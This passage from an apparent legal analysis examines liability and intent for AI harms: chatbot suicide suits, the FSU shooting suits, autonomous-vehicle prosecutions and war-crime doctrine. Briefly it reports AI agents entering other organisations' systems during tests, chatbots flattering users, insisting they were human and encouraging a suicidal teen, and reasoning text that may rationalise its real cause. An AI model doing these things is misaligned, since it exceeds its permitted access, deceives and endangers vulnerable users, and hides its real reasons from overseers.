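Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major labs have identified. He also mentioned the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models entered real systems during tests, but it could backfire as a legal argument. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. If they identified it only afterwards, the argument helps OpenAI in this case but will not help the next company, which Mishcon de Reya expects to find it harder to plead ignorance after the attention this break-in received.

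Press reports up to early December mention no ruling in either case. Both plaintiffs most need a dated record showing that someone at OpenAI knew, before the tests resumed on 7 July, that its agents had already entered other organisations' systems. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and, according to his complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

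## Chatbot death and injury suits: from intent to the standard of care

Families who sue over deaths linked to chatbots mostly argue that the company designed the chatbot badly, tested it too little or failed to warn people about it, rather than that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew about a particular user. A court can decide such claims, under negligence or product liability law, largely from what the company did.

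### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he downloaded it in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and he wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her right away. The reply was "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

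His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. This is her account of events. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume it was true when she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in her *Order* (2025).

Garcia challenged choices made by people at the company. She did not claim that anybody wrote the character's last message or wanted her son to die. The app did not check users' ages, and its listing rated it suitable for twelve-year-olds. Users could not exclude indecent content. The characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia's lawyers could question an employee under oath about each of these choices, but no employee could have explained the wording of the last message.

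Conway let nearly every claim proceed.

| Claim | Mental state required | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | None; a lack of reasonable care is enough | Allowed |
| **Defective product** | None | Allowed for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it |
| **Failure to warn** | None; a risk the company should have known about is enough | Allowed |
| **Deceptive and unfair practices** | No intent to deceive | Allowed |
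| **Unjust enrichment** | Knowledge of the benefit received | Allowed |
| **Negligence through breach of a child-protection statute** | The statute covers "intentionally" simulating sexual activity online | Allowed |
| **Aiding and abetting (against Google)** | Actual knowledge of the wrongdoing | Allowed |
| **Intentional infliction of emotional distress** | Intent or recklessness | Dismissed |

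The emotional distress claim failed for reasons other than intent. Conway held that the conduct was not outrageous enough, since Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Florida law generally doesn't make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway relied on a broader rule from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), under which a duty arises from any activity that creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Conway found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it anyway.

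The product claim was harder, because courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in games and films that had allegedly led a young man to kill were not products. Conway allowed Garcia's claim only to the extent that it arose from the app's design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

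This distinction works well for the missing age check, which has nothing to do with ideas, but badly for the last message. A video game stores a writer's dialogue separately from the software that displays it. In a language model, the same trained parameters produce the stutter, the affectionate tone and the fatal reply, so a lawyer can call the reply either an idea or a malfunction. Conway's "only possible because" reasoning is also too broad, since a dangerous passage in a book reaches readers only because somebody printed it. It would be more useful to ask whether a practical change to the app would have prevented the reply.

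### Speech that nobody meant

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer vendor once did for young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

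Garcia argued that speech requires expressive intent, meaning that someone intends to convey a message. The company replied that courts use that test only for conduct, such as burning a flag. Conway accepted this but held that words must be expressive too. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If a platform writes an algorithm to delete posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If the owners tell a language model to delete "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify, it is less clear that any human chose to exclude a particular message. Conway thought the characters' output was closer to the second case.

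If nobody meant what a model wrote, that helps a developer accused of fraud but, on Conway's reasoning, weakens the developer's free speech defence. However, the company was relying on its users' right to receive the output, and Conway didn't explain why a reader's right should depend on a writer's intention. People can learn from a text or enjoy it whether or not anyone meant it.

### The claims that needed knowledge or intent

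Google could be liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew that Character Technologies was doing wrong; recklessness was not enough. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety policies when it refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot that Character's two founders had built while working at Google. Google staff had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text written by a chatbot. The founders left and launched Character.AI, for which Google supplied computing power. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with their company and hired them back.

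Conway held that Google's internal research could support an inference of actual knowledge. This was generous to Garcia, since Google might have known that its own unreleased model was dangerous but assumed that the founders had made theirs safer. Letters or e-mails between the two companies could have settled the question.

Conway paid less attention to intent in the child-protection claim. The statute applies to a person who intentionally simulates sexual activity live online and knows or should know that a viewer is under 16. The parties argued about whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity, and Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had said enough about this. No employee wrote the messages, but her order doesn't discuss who acted intentionally. That question would have been difficult to avoid at trial.

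In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations could support her claims if they were true. No court found that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope".

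### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to Joshi's *Complaint* (2026), the gunman was a student who had talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, guns and earlier school shootings, and had asked how many victims it took to make national news and when the student union was busiest. He also asked for help with homework, workouts and his hair. Joshi alleges that the conversations together would have shown "any thinking human" that he was planning an attack, but that ChatGPT did not "connect the dots".

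Two more suits followed. Madison Askins's *Complaint* (2026), filed in July, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).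 The press has not yet reported a ruling on these arguments.

OpenAI's statement that it "could not have known" may mean that no employee read the conversations. Joshi seems to agree with that, since she complains that ChatGPT never passed them to a human reviewer. This would defeat a claim that required actual knowledge, but not a negligence claim. OpenAI has a real defence if it means instead that no reasonable system could have picked this man out from its other users in time.

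Joshi's complaint makes the shooter look easier to identify beforehand than he was, because it was written after the shooting and selects the alarming messages from hundreds of chats. Some of the most alarming messages also came very late. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university.

Causation is a further problem for Joshi. She alleges that shortly before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate a shotgun. That would anger a jury, but by her own account the shotgun did not fire and the gunman used a handgun instead, so the advice injured nobody. OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available "broadly across public sources" (Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*), which implies that the gunman could have found them elsewhere. Joshi's better argument, though also the hardest to prove,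 is that months of flattery from ChatGPT emboldened him, which public sources would not have done.

Unlike Garcia's case, Joshi's involves a crime against a bystander. Her claim doesn't require that her husband used ChatGPT, because Florida's product liability law protects foreseeable bystanders. But courts are reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deliberate crime, and *Meow Media* is a difficult precedent for her. She can answer that game makers learn nothing about their players, whereas the gunman typed his interests into OpenAI's own system.

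### Florida's own lawsuit

Florida's case avoids most of these difficulties. On 1 June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court. It was the first suit by a state against the company over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on public nuisance and on the state's ban on deceptive and unfair practices.

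For the deception claim, Uthmeier can compare OpenAI's advertising with the product and does not have to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the shooting. The complaint quotes assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and contrasts them with reports of suicides and addiction. Some of its evidence is less relevant, such as a study in which AI chatbots got about 45% of questions about the news wrong. That figure covers several companies' products and has little to do with children's safety.

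A federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Uthmeier filed a new request there on 28 September (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The deceptive advertising claim can't easily justify an order that broad, since OpenAI could stop deceiving people by changing its advertisements. The nuisance claim would have to support most of the order.

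### How much must a developer foresee?

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Foreseeability matters at more than one of these steps. Under *McCain*, a foreseeable general zone of risk is enough for duty, but for causation the court considers whether the particular injury was foreseeable. Even then, the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen.

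Two British cases, both involving burns from something obviously hot, show how much depends on how a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded and burned him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so he won. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover underwent a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over a man nearby, who lost his case.

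The same choice about how specifically to describe the harm decides most claims about learned behaviour. Every developer can foresee that a chatbot might say something that hurts a vulnerable person, so a foreseeability requirement framed that broadly excludes nothing, but no developer could foresee that this character would tell this boy to come home on this night. The Singapore judges in Quoine had the same trouble when they asked for a type of mistake and then described a rare combination of events.

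The Law Commission's view, that the harm need only fall within a foreseeable risk of the activity, is closer to *Hughes*. A court would still have to decide how broadly to define the risk. A sensible definition would describe behaviour that somebody could have tested for. "A romantic character stays in role when a child hints at suicide" is specific enough to test in an afternoon and general enough to cover Sewell's case. If a reasonable test would probably have revealed the behaviour, a developer shouldn't escape liability because nobody predicted the chatbot's exact words.

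The plaintiff must then show that the breach caused the harm. An expert with a saved copy of the model could replay a conversation with a suicide safeguard switched on to see whether the reply changes, but this test could not show whether the user would have lived. In California, AB 316 would stop a developer from arguing that the chatbot caused the death autonomously, but the developer could still argue that the death would have happened anyway.

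### Reasonable testing or a reasonable therapist?

A plaintiff can try to prove carelessness by comparing the developer with other developers, or by comparing the chatbot with a person. Jacob Irwin takes the first approach. He says ChatGPT encouraged a delusion that he had a theory of faster-than-light travel, and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of cutting safety testing short to get the product to market. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, comes closer to the second approach. They say ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Uthmeier made the comparison with a person most bluntly when he said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

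The outcome can depend on whether the court judges the chatbot's reply or the developer's testing. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations with suicidal users, and the model gives a dangerous reply in four. The developer fixes what it can, publishes the result and releases the model. Later a real user receives a dangerous reply. A therapist who gave that reply would probably be negligent, however good her other sessions were. If the court holds the chatbot's reply to the same standard, the developer is liable for every serious error, which is close to strict liability. If the court judges the testing instead, the user's family may get nothing, because the developer may have tested as carefully as anyone could.

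The human comparison is also hard to apply, because a court would first have to decide what the person is supposed to know. A librarian asked by a student when the student union is busiest would simply answer, but a counsellor who had listened to that student for months might call the police. Joshi's "thinking human" has apparently read all the conversations at once, which no person did and which ChatGPT may not have been able to do. Her evidence that ChatGPT had some memory is that it once recalled that the user had become a Christian.

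Comparing developers fits negligence better, because the company owes the duty. A jury may still infer that the testing was poor if the chatbot's reply was so bad that any competent test would have caught it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go further and want courts to judge AI by objective standards generally, because it has no intentions.

Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

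B < P × L

Suppose a hundred million people use a chatbot in a year and one of them is planning a shooting. A filter flags him and one in ten thousand of the other users. Reviewers must then read about 10,000 conversations at $20 each, or $200,000 in all. They have a one-in-five chance of recognising the danger and alerting the police in time. If the shooting would cause $20 million of harm, the review is worth $4 million, so a company that skips it looks negligent.

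But strangers will also have read the private conversations of 10,000 harmless people, and the police may have visited some of them. If a jury puts the cost of this at $500 per person, the burden rises to $5.2 million and the company was right not to take the precaution. OpenAI could make this argument, but it would be less convincing from a company that already reads users' conversations for other purposes.

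### Defective design, and Europe's rule without fault

Under product liability, a court considers the product and not the care that went into it. American states use two main tests for defective design: whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and declined to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design, though they may offer one as evidence.

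A parent who installs an app rated for twelve-year-olds doesn't expect it to carry on a romance with her son, so Garcia's case would have been fairly strong under the consumer test. The test is harder to apply to a general chatbot that consumers know makes mistakes. Comparing the chatbot with an alternative design would give the jury firmer evidence. An expert could take a version that stops role-playing and offers a crisis line when a user hints at suicide, run it and the original through the same thousand conversations, and count the dangerous replies. She could also measure the drawback of the change by counting how often the safer version spoils a harmless story about death.

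Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider its ability to keep learning when they decide this. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so it is not a defence that nobody programmed the product to behave that way.

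Several of its rules would help families like Garcia's. Medically recognised psychological injury counts as damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, which would matter in a case like Joshi's. She would still have to establish that ChatGPT was defective and helped to cause the shooting.

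Foreseeability becomes relevant again as a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. The test is objective, so the company's own knowledge doesn't matter. A chatbot developer would rarely meet this test, because a tester can usually discover a dangerous reply by asking the right question. The preamble also provides that information is not a product, so European judges will have to separate a chatbot's words from its design, as Conway did.

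Existing products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can make software count as new. Since developers replace their models every few months, the directive will probably cover most chatbots in Europe soon.

### Where intent returns

Plaintiffs who want punitive damages usually still have to prove a guilty state of mind. In Florida, they need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The statute defines gross negligence much like recklessness, as conscious disregard for life or safety.

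The state's limits on punitive damages depend on the defendant's intent and motive. The ordinary limit is three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. It rises to four times or $2 million if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a manager or policymaker actually knew that injury was highly likely. There is no limit if the defendant specifically intended to harm the claimant.

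This explains why complaints that don't need to prove intent still contain so many allegations about it. Joshi alleges that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that its model GPT-4o had become sycophantic and manipulative, and that the company released it anyway. If she finds the warning, it would be good evidence of conscious disregard for users. It would be weaker evidence of conscious disregard for strangers whom a user might shoot, unless the warning mentioned violence.

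Irwin's complaint refers to OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". A company can intend to shorten its testing without intending anyone's psychosis, just as a driver can intend to speed without intending a crash. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. Tort law treats practical certainty as intent, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would apply this rule only when the harm is to a particular person or a small group in one place. Otherwise the law would treat every company that builds a long tunnel as intending the accidents its engineers expect. OpenAI's statistics about distressed users would therefore be better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

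Uthmeier's deception claim has a lower threshold. Florida can fine a company up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive, so an honest but careless advertiser can be fined too.

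## Criminal cases: fault in the people nearest the system

Ordinary carelessness is rarely enough for a serious criminal charge. After two fatal American crashes involving automated driving, prosecutors each time charged only the person in the driver's seat. Neither driver had wanted to hurt anyone, so the charges relied on gross negligence or recklessness.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was behind the wheel.

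According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

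Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking at that point. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second, and by the end of it, braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation Uber's rules allowed only an alarm and a gentle slowdown, which began 0.2 seconds before the impact.

A trained model probably produced the classification errors, but people wrote the one-second rule, and Uber told investigators the reason for it. A prosecutor could have questioned those people about the rule, as Coscia's prosecutors questioned the designer of his programs.

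Uber had made other choices that increased the danger, such as having its system switch off Volvo's own emergency braking. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had technical reasons for switching the braking off, since the two systems' radars interfered with each other, but the companies solved that problem within nine months of the crash.

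In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from each car to run more cars. It filmed the remaining operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired nine of them.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. Investigators found that she had a clear view of Herzberg and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The board doesn't assign legal blame, so its findings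 didn't bind prosecutors.

### The charging decisions

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, as Jones Day (2019) noted, and wrote eight months before the safety board adopted its report. She sent Vasquez's case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

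Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

In Arizona, negligent homicide requires that the defendant grossly failed to notice a serious risk and caused a death. Endangerment doesn't require a death, but it requires recklessness, which means the defendant was aware of the risk. The lesser charge therefore requires a more culpable mental state. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez accepted that she had knowingly put someone in danger, but not that she had killed Herzberg.

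### People v. Riad

Kevin Aziz Riad was a customer using a finished product. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had braked, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

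Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. In California, gross negligence means driving in a way that creates a high risk of death or serious injury, when a reasonable person would have known of that risk. Prosecutors did not need to show that Riad meant to run the light, or even that he saw it. He faced more than seven years in prison but received probation.

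Six months after the sentence, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to make sure Autopilot drivers paid attention (Fortune (2023)). The recall suggests Tesla shared the fault for inattentive driving, though it came too late to show what the company knew in 2019. Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought both Tesla and Riad should face harsher consequences, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

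### Fault or availability?

Both drivers deserved some blame. If Vasquez had been watching the road and the car had still hit Herzberg, a prosecutor would have had very little to charge her with, because sitting nearest to the system was not enough for a charge. But her fault doesn't explain why nobody else was charged.

The evidence probably better explains why prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber. Phone records showed when she was streaming, and Uber's camera showed where she was looking. To make a case against Uber, prosecutors would have had to piece together decisions that various people made over many months and persuade a jury that those decisions together were a gross departure from reasonable care. Uber would have answered, fairly, that Vasquez broke its rules. But it had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that another would.

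*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when such a system fails. This is a weak defence for Vasquez, who would have had several seconds to respond if she had looked up, but a stronger argument against Uber. The safety board described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning people stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. An employer that has people supervise such a machine alone should expect some of them to stop paying attention.

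So the charges against both drivers reflected their fault, but the decision to charge only them seems to have depended more on who was available to charge. This conclusion is tentative, because Polk may have had good reasons that she didn't publish, and both cases ended in pleas, without a trial that might have examined the companies' share of the fault.

### A bot that bought ecstasy

The people nearest to the Random Darknet Shopper were the artists who made it, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik. They gave the program a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. It picked items at random from Agora, an illicit online market, and had sellers post them to a Swiss gallery. One parcel contained ten ecstasy pills. Vice counted the other 12 purchases as legal, but that seems doubtful, since they included a counterfeit handbag and, according to Sophos (2015), a scan of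 a fake Hungarian passport.

The public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the bot and its purchases in January 2015 but dropped the case three months later. According to the artists, he considered possession of the pills a reasonable way to prompt public debate and thought the public interest in the questions they raised justified exhibiting them. Thomas Hansjakob, whom The Washington Times (2015) identified as a police spokesman, said the artists "never intended to sell it or consume it".

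Neither explanation relied on the idea that the bot, rather than the artists, had committed the offence. The prosecutor also did not have to decide what the artists intended when they switched the bot on, because he was investigating possession, and the artists knew what the pills were by the time they were on display. Weisskopf objected that the pills had never been in anybody's pocket.

A charge over the purchase would have been harder. Suppose one listing in ten was for drugs. After 13 random purchases, the chance of at least one drug purchase would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. If three in ten were for drugs, the chance would be about 99%. Even if the artists hoped the bot would buy trainers every week, the longer it ran, the closer they came to being practically certain that it would buy drugs.

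*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) considers variations on the case. If the makers intended the bot to buy drugs, or knew that it would, they are guilty as if they had used an innocent person to buy them. If they only took an unreasonable risk, for example by setting no limits on what the bot could buy, they are guilty only if the offence covers recklessness or negligence.

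The second variation would be easier to prosecute under Swiss law than under American law. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if he considers a result possible and accepts it, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. The artists sent a random shopper into a drug market to see what would happen, so a Swiss court could plausibly have found that they intended the purchase. It is much less clear whether the same attitude is enough for a war crime.

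### Article 30 and the known risk

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a consequence if he has that same awareness, and he knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

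In 2007 the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that *dolus eventualis* could be enough. In 2009 another panel rejected this in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case, and later rulings have required something close to certainty. The statute's wording supports the stricter reading, since "will occur" doesn't naturally mean "may occur".

Supporters of the broader reading can cite other parts of international law. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) cites a Red Cross commentary on the crime of attacking civilians, which covers someone who "accepts the possibility of it happening" without being certain that it will. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Two courts could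 therefore reach different verdicts on a commander from the same facts.

### A commander with a known error rate

Suppose a general uses a learned system that picks out enemy buildings from drone footage. In tests, one in fifty of the buildings it selected was civilian. When she approves 200 strikes, she should expect about four to hit civilian buildings, and the chance that at least one will is 98%.

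A court tries particular strikes, and for each one she had good reason to think that the target was military. Near-certainty that civilian deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events" over the whole campaign is therefore not enough. If it were, it would be hard to acquit any general who ordered a long artillery bombardment, since some shells always go astray. She may not even be reckless, because recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and her system is the safer choice if human analysts pick the wrong building one time in twenty.

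Suppose the tests also showed that the system is wrong about half the time when it selects a walled compound in a city. The general reads this and approves a strike on such a compound without further checks, and the strike hits a school. She knowingly took a large risk, and a court following the Galić approach would probably convict her. Under the ICC's approach she could be acquitted, because a 50% chance is far from certainty. That is a poor result for a court that exists to try the worst crimes, and it is the best argument for the broader reading.

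Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains that learned systems make awareness harder to prove because engineers can't anticipate everything a system will meet on a battlefield, so they can't say precisely what it will do there. An error rate helps a prosecutor because it can show that a system was unsafe even if nobody can predict its next mistake. But a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of how the system will perform in another. If the tests took place in open desert, the general can argue that she didn't know how the system would perform in a city. The prosecutor can answer that she knew nobody had tested it there, which is again evidence of recklessness, not certainty.

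### Coco's modes of liability, and the opposing view

A prosecutor needs to show both a mental state and a mode of liability, which is the legal route that connects a person to a crime. Coco tests the existing modes on hypothetical cases. In one, a general under pressure for results ignores a weapon's record of mistaking civilians for combatants, and the weapon destroys a school.

| Mode of liability | What it requires | Coco's assessment for autonomous weapons |
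|---|---|---|
| **Direct perpetration** | Committing the crime oneself | Fits best, because the weapon is the general's tool |
| **Perpetration through another person** | Using someone else to commit it | An AI system isn't a person, but the general would be a perpetrator either way |
| **Joint perpetration** | An essential contribution to a shared plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime | Works if, for example, an analyst hid the errors and an engineer overrode the safeguards |
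| **Extended joint criminal enterprise** | A foreseeable crime outside a shared criminal plan | Fails if only the machine acted; ICC judges avoid it |
| **Aiding and abetting** | Helping with a crime; at the ICC, for the purpose of facilitating it | Reaches developers who help human criminals, but not a machine acting alone |
| **Superior responsibility** | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that a commander knew or should have known about | A weapon isn't a subordinate |

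Three of these modes make one person answer for another's crime, which is a problem because a machine that can't form a guilty mind can't commit a crime. Coco also rejects punishing the machine, so he relies on direct perpetration. This brings back the dispute over Article 30, because the general is guilty only if recklessness is enough.

The main opposing view, as Coco reports it, is that superior responsibility could cover commanders who fail to prevent crimes by AI systems under their control. This would greatly change the result, because the standard for military commanders includes what they "should have known". A general who never asked for the system's test results might be guilty under it, although she would not be liable under any other mode in the table.

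Coco answers that controlling a weapon is different from controlling people, and that the doctrine requires subordinates who commit crimes. He accepts that it applies when human subordinates misuse the system. He is right about the existing law, particularly because the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. But his opponents have identified a gap that leaves a commander better off not reading the reports. Coco mentions that the gap could be closed by treating superior responsibility as a separate offence of failing to act. A commander would then have a duty to take feasible precautions, whether the danger came from soldiers or from software. He thinks this could require significant legal development, and suggests that states consider lower mental thresholds as they negotiate rules on AI.

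### The Minab school strike

During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In November, Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the press reports don't establish who approved the target, what that person had seen, or whether an AI system had recommended it.

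"Ignored warnings" could mean different things in court. If an analyst told the approving officer that the building was a school, and he believed her but approved the attack anyway, he knew he was attacking a school. If the warnings were only that the intelligence files were often out of date, he is closer to the general who knew the error rate. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so national law would probably decide which of these mental states is enough to convict.

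The approving officer would also be the easiest person to charge, since military records normally show who authorised a strike. Someone else may have left the old intelligence in the files, or set a pace that gave the officer no time to check it. Investigators would have to trace those decisions too before they could tell whether the officer was most at fault.

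## Evidence of purpose: training records, prompts, reasoning text and model internals

The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, told jurors that they couldn't "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. They had to judge by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the computer scientist Hal Ashton quotes the remark and responds that experts can look inside an algorithm.

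A court has to decide what people wanted or knew, and even a perfect understanding of an AI system's internals would explain only the system. If an agent enters someone else's server, the log is strong evidence of what the agent did, but it is evidence of what an engineer knew only if she opened it.

| Source | What it can show about people | What it can show about the system | How it can mislead |
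|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data and rewards** | What the developer chose to encourage | Which behaviour earned a reward | The model may have learned something else that scores well |
| **Published behaviour specification** | What the developer said it wanted | Little on its own | The developer may not have trained or tested for it |
| **System prompt and user's prompt** | What the deployer and user asked for or forbade | What the model had in front of it | The model may not follow the instruction |
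| **Test results** | What the developer could expect from that date | How often it misbehaves in tests | Real use may differ from the test |
| **Action logs** | What staff could have seen | What it did, step by step | They may have gaps or false entries |
| **Reasoning text** | What staff could have read | The plans and reasons it wrote down | It may leave out or rationalise the real cause |
| **Readings of internal activity** | Little, unless someone took them beforehand | Which concepts were probably active | The tools sometimes produce false descriptions |

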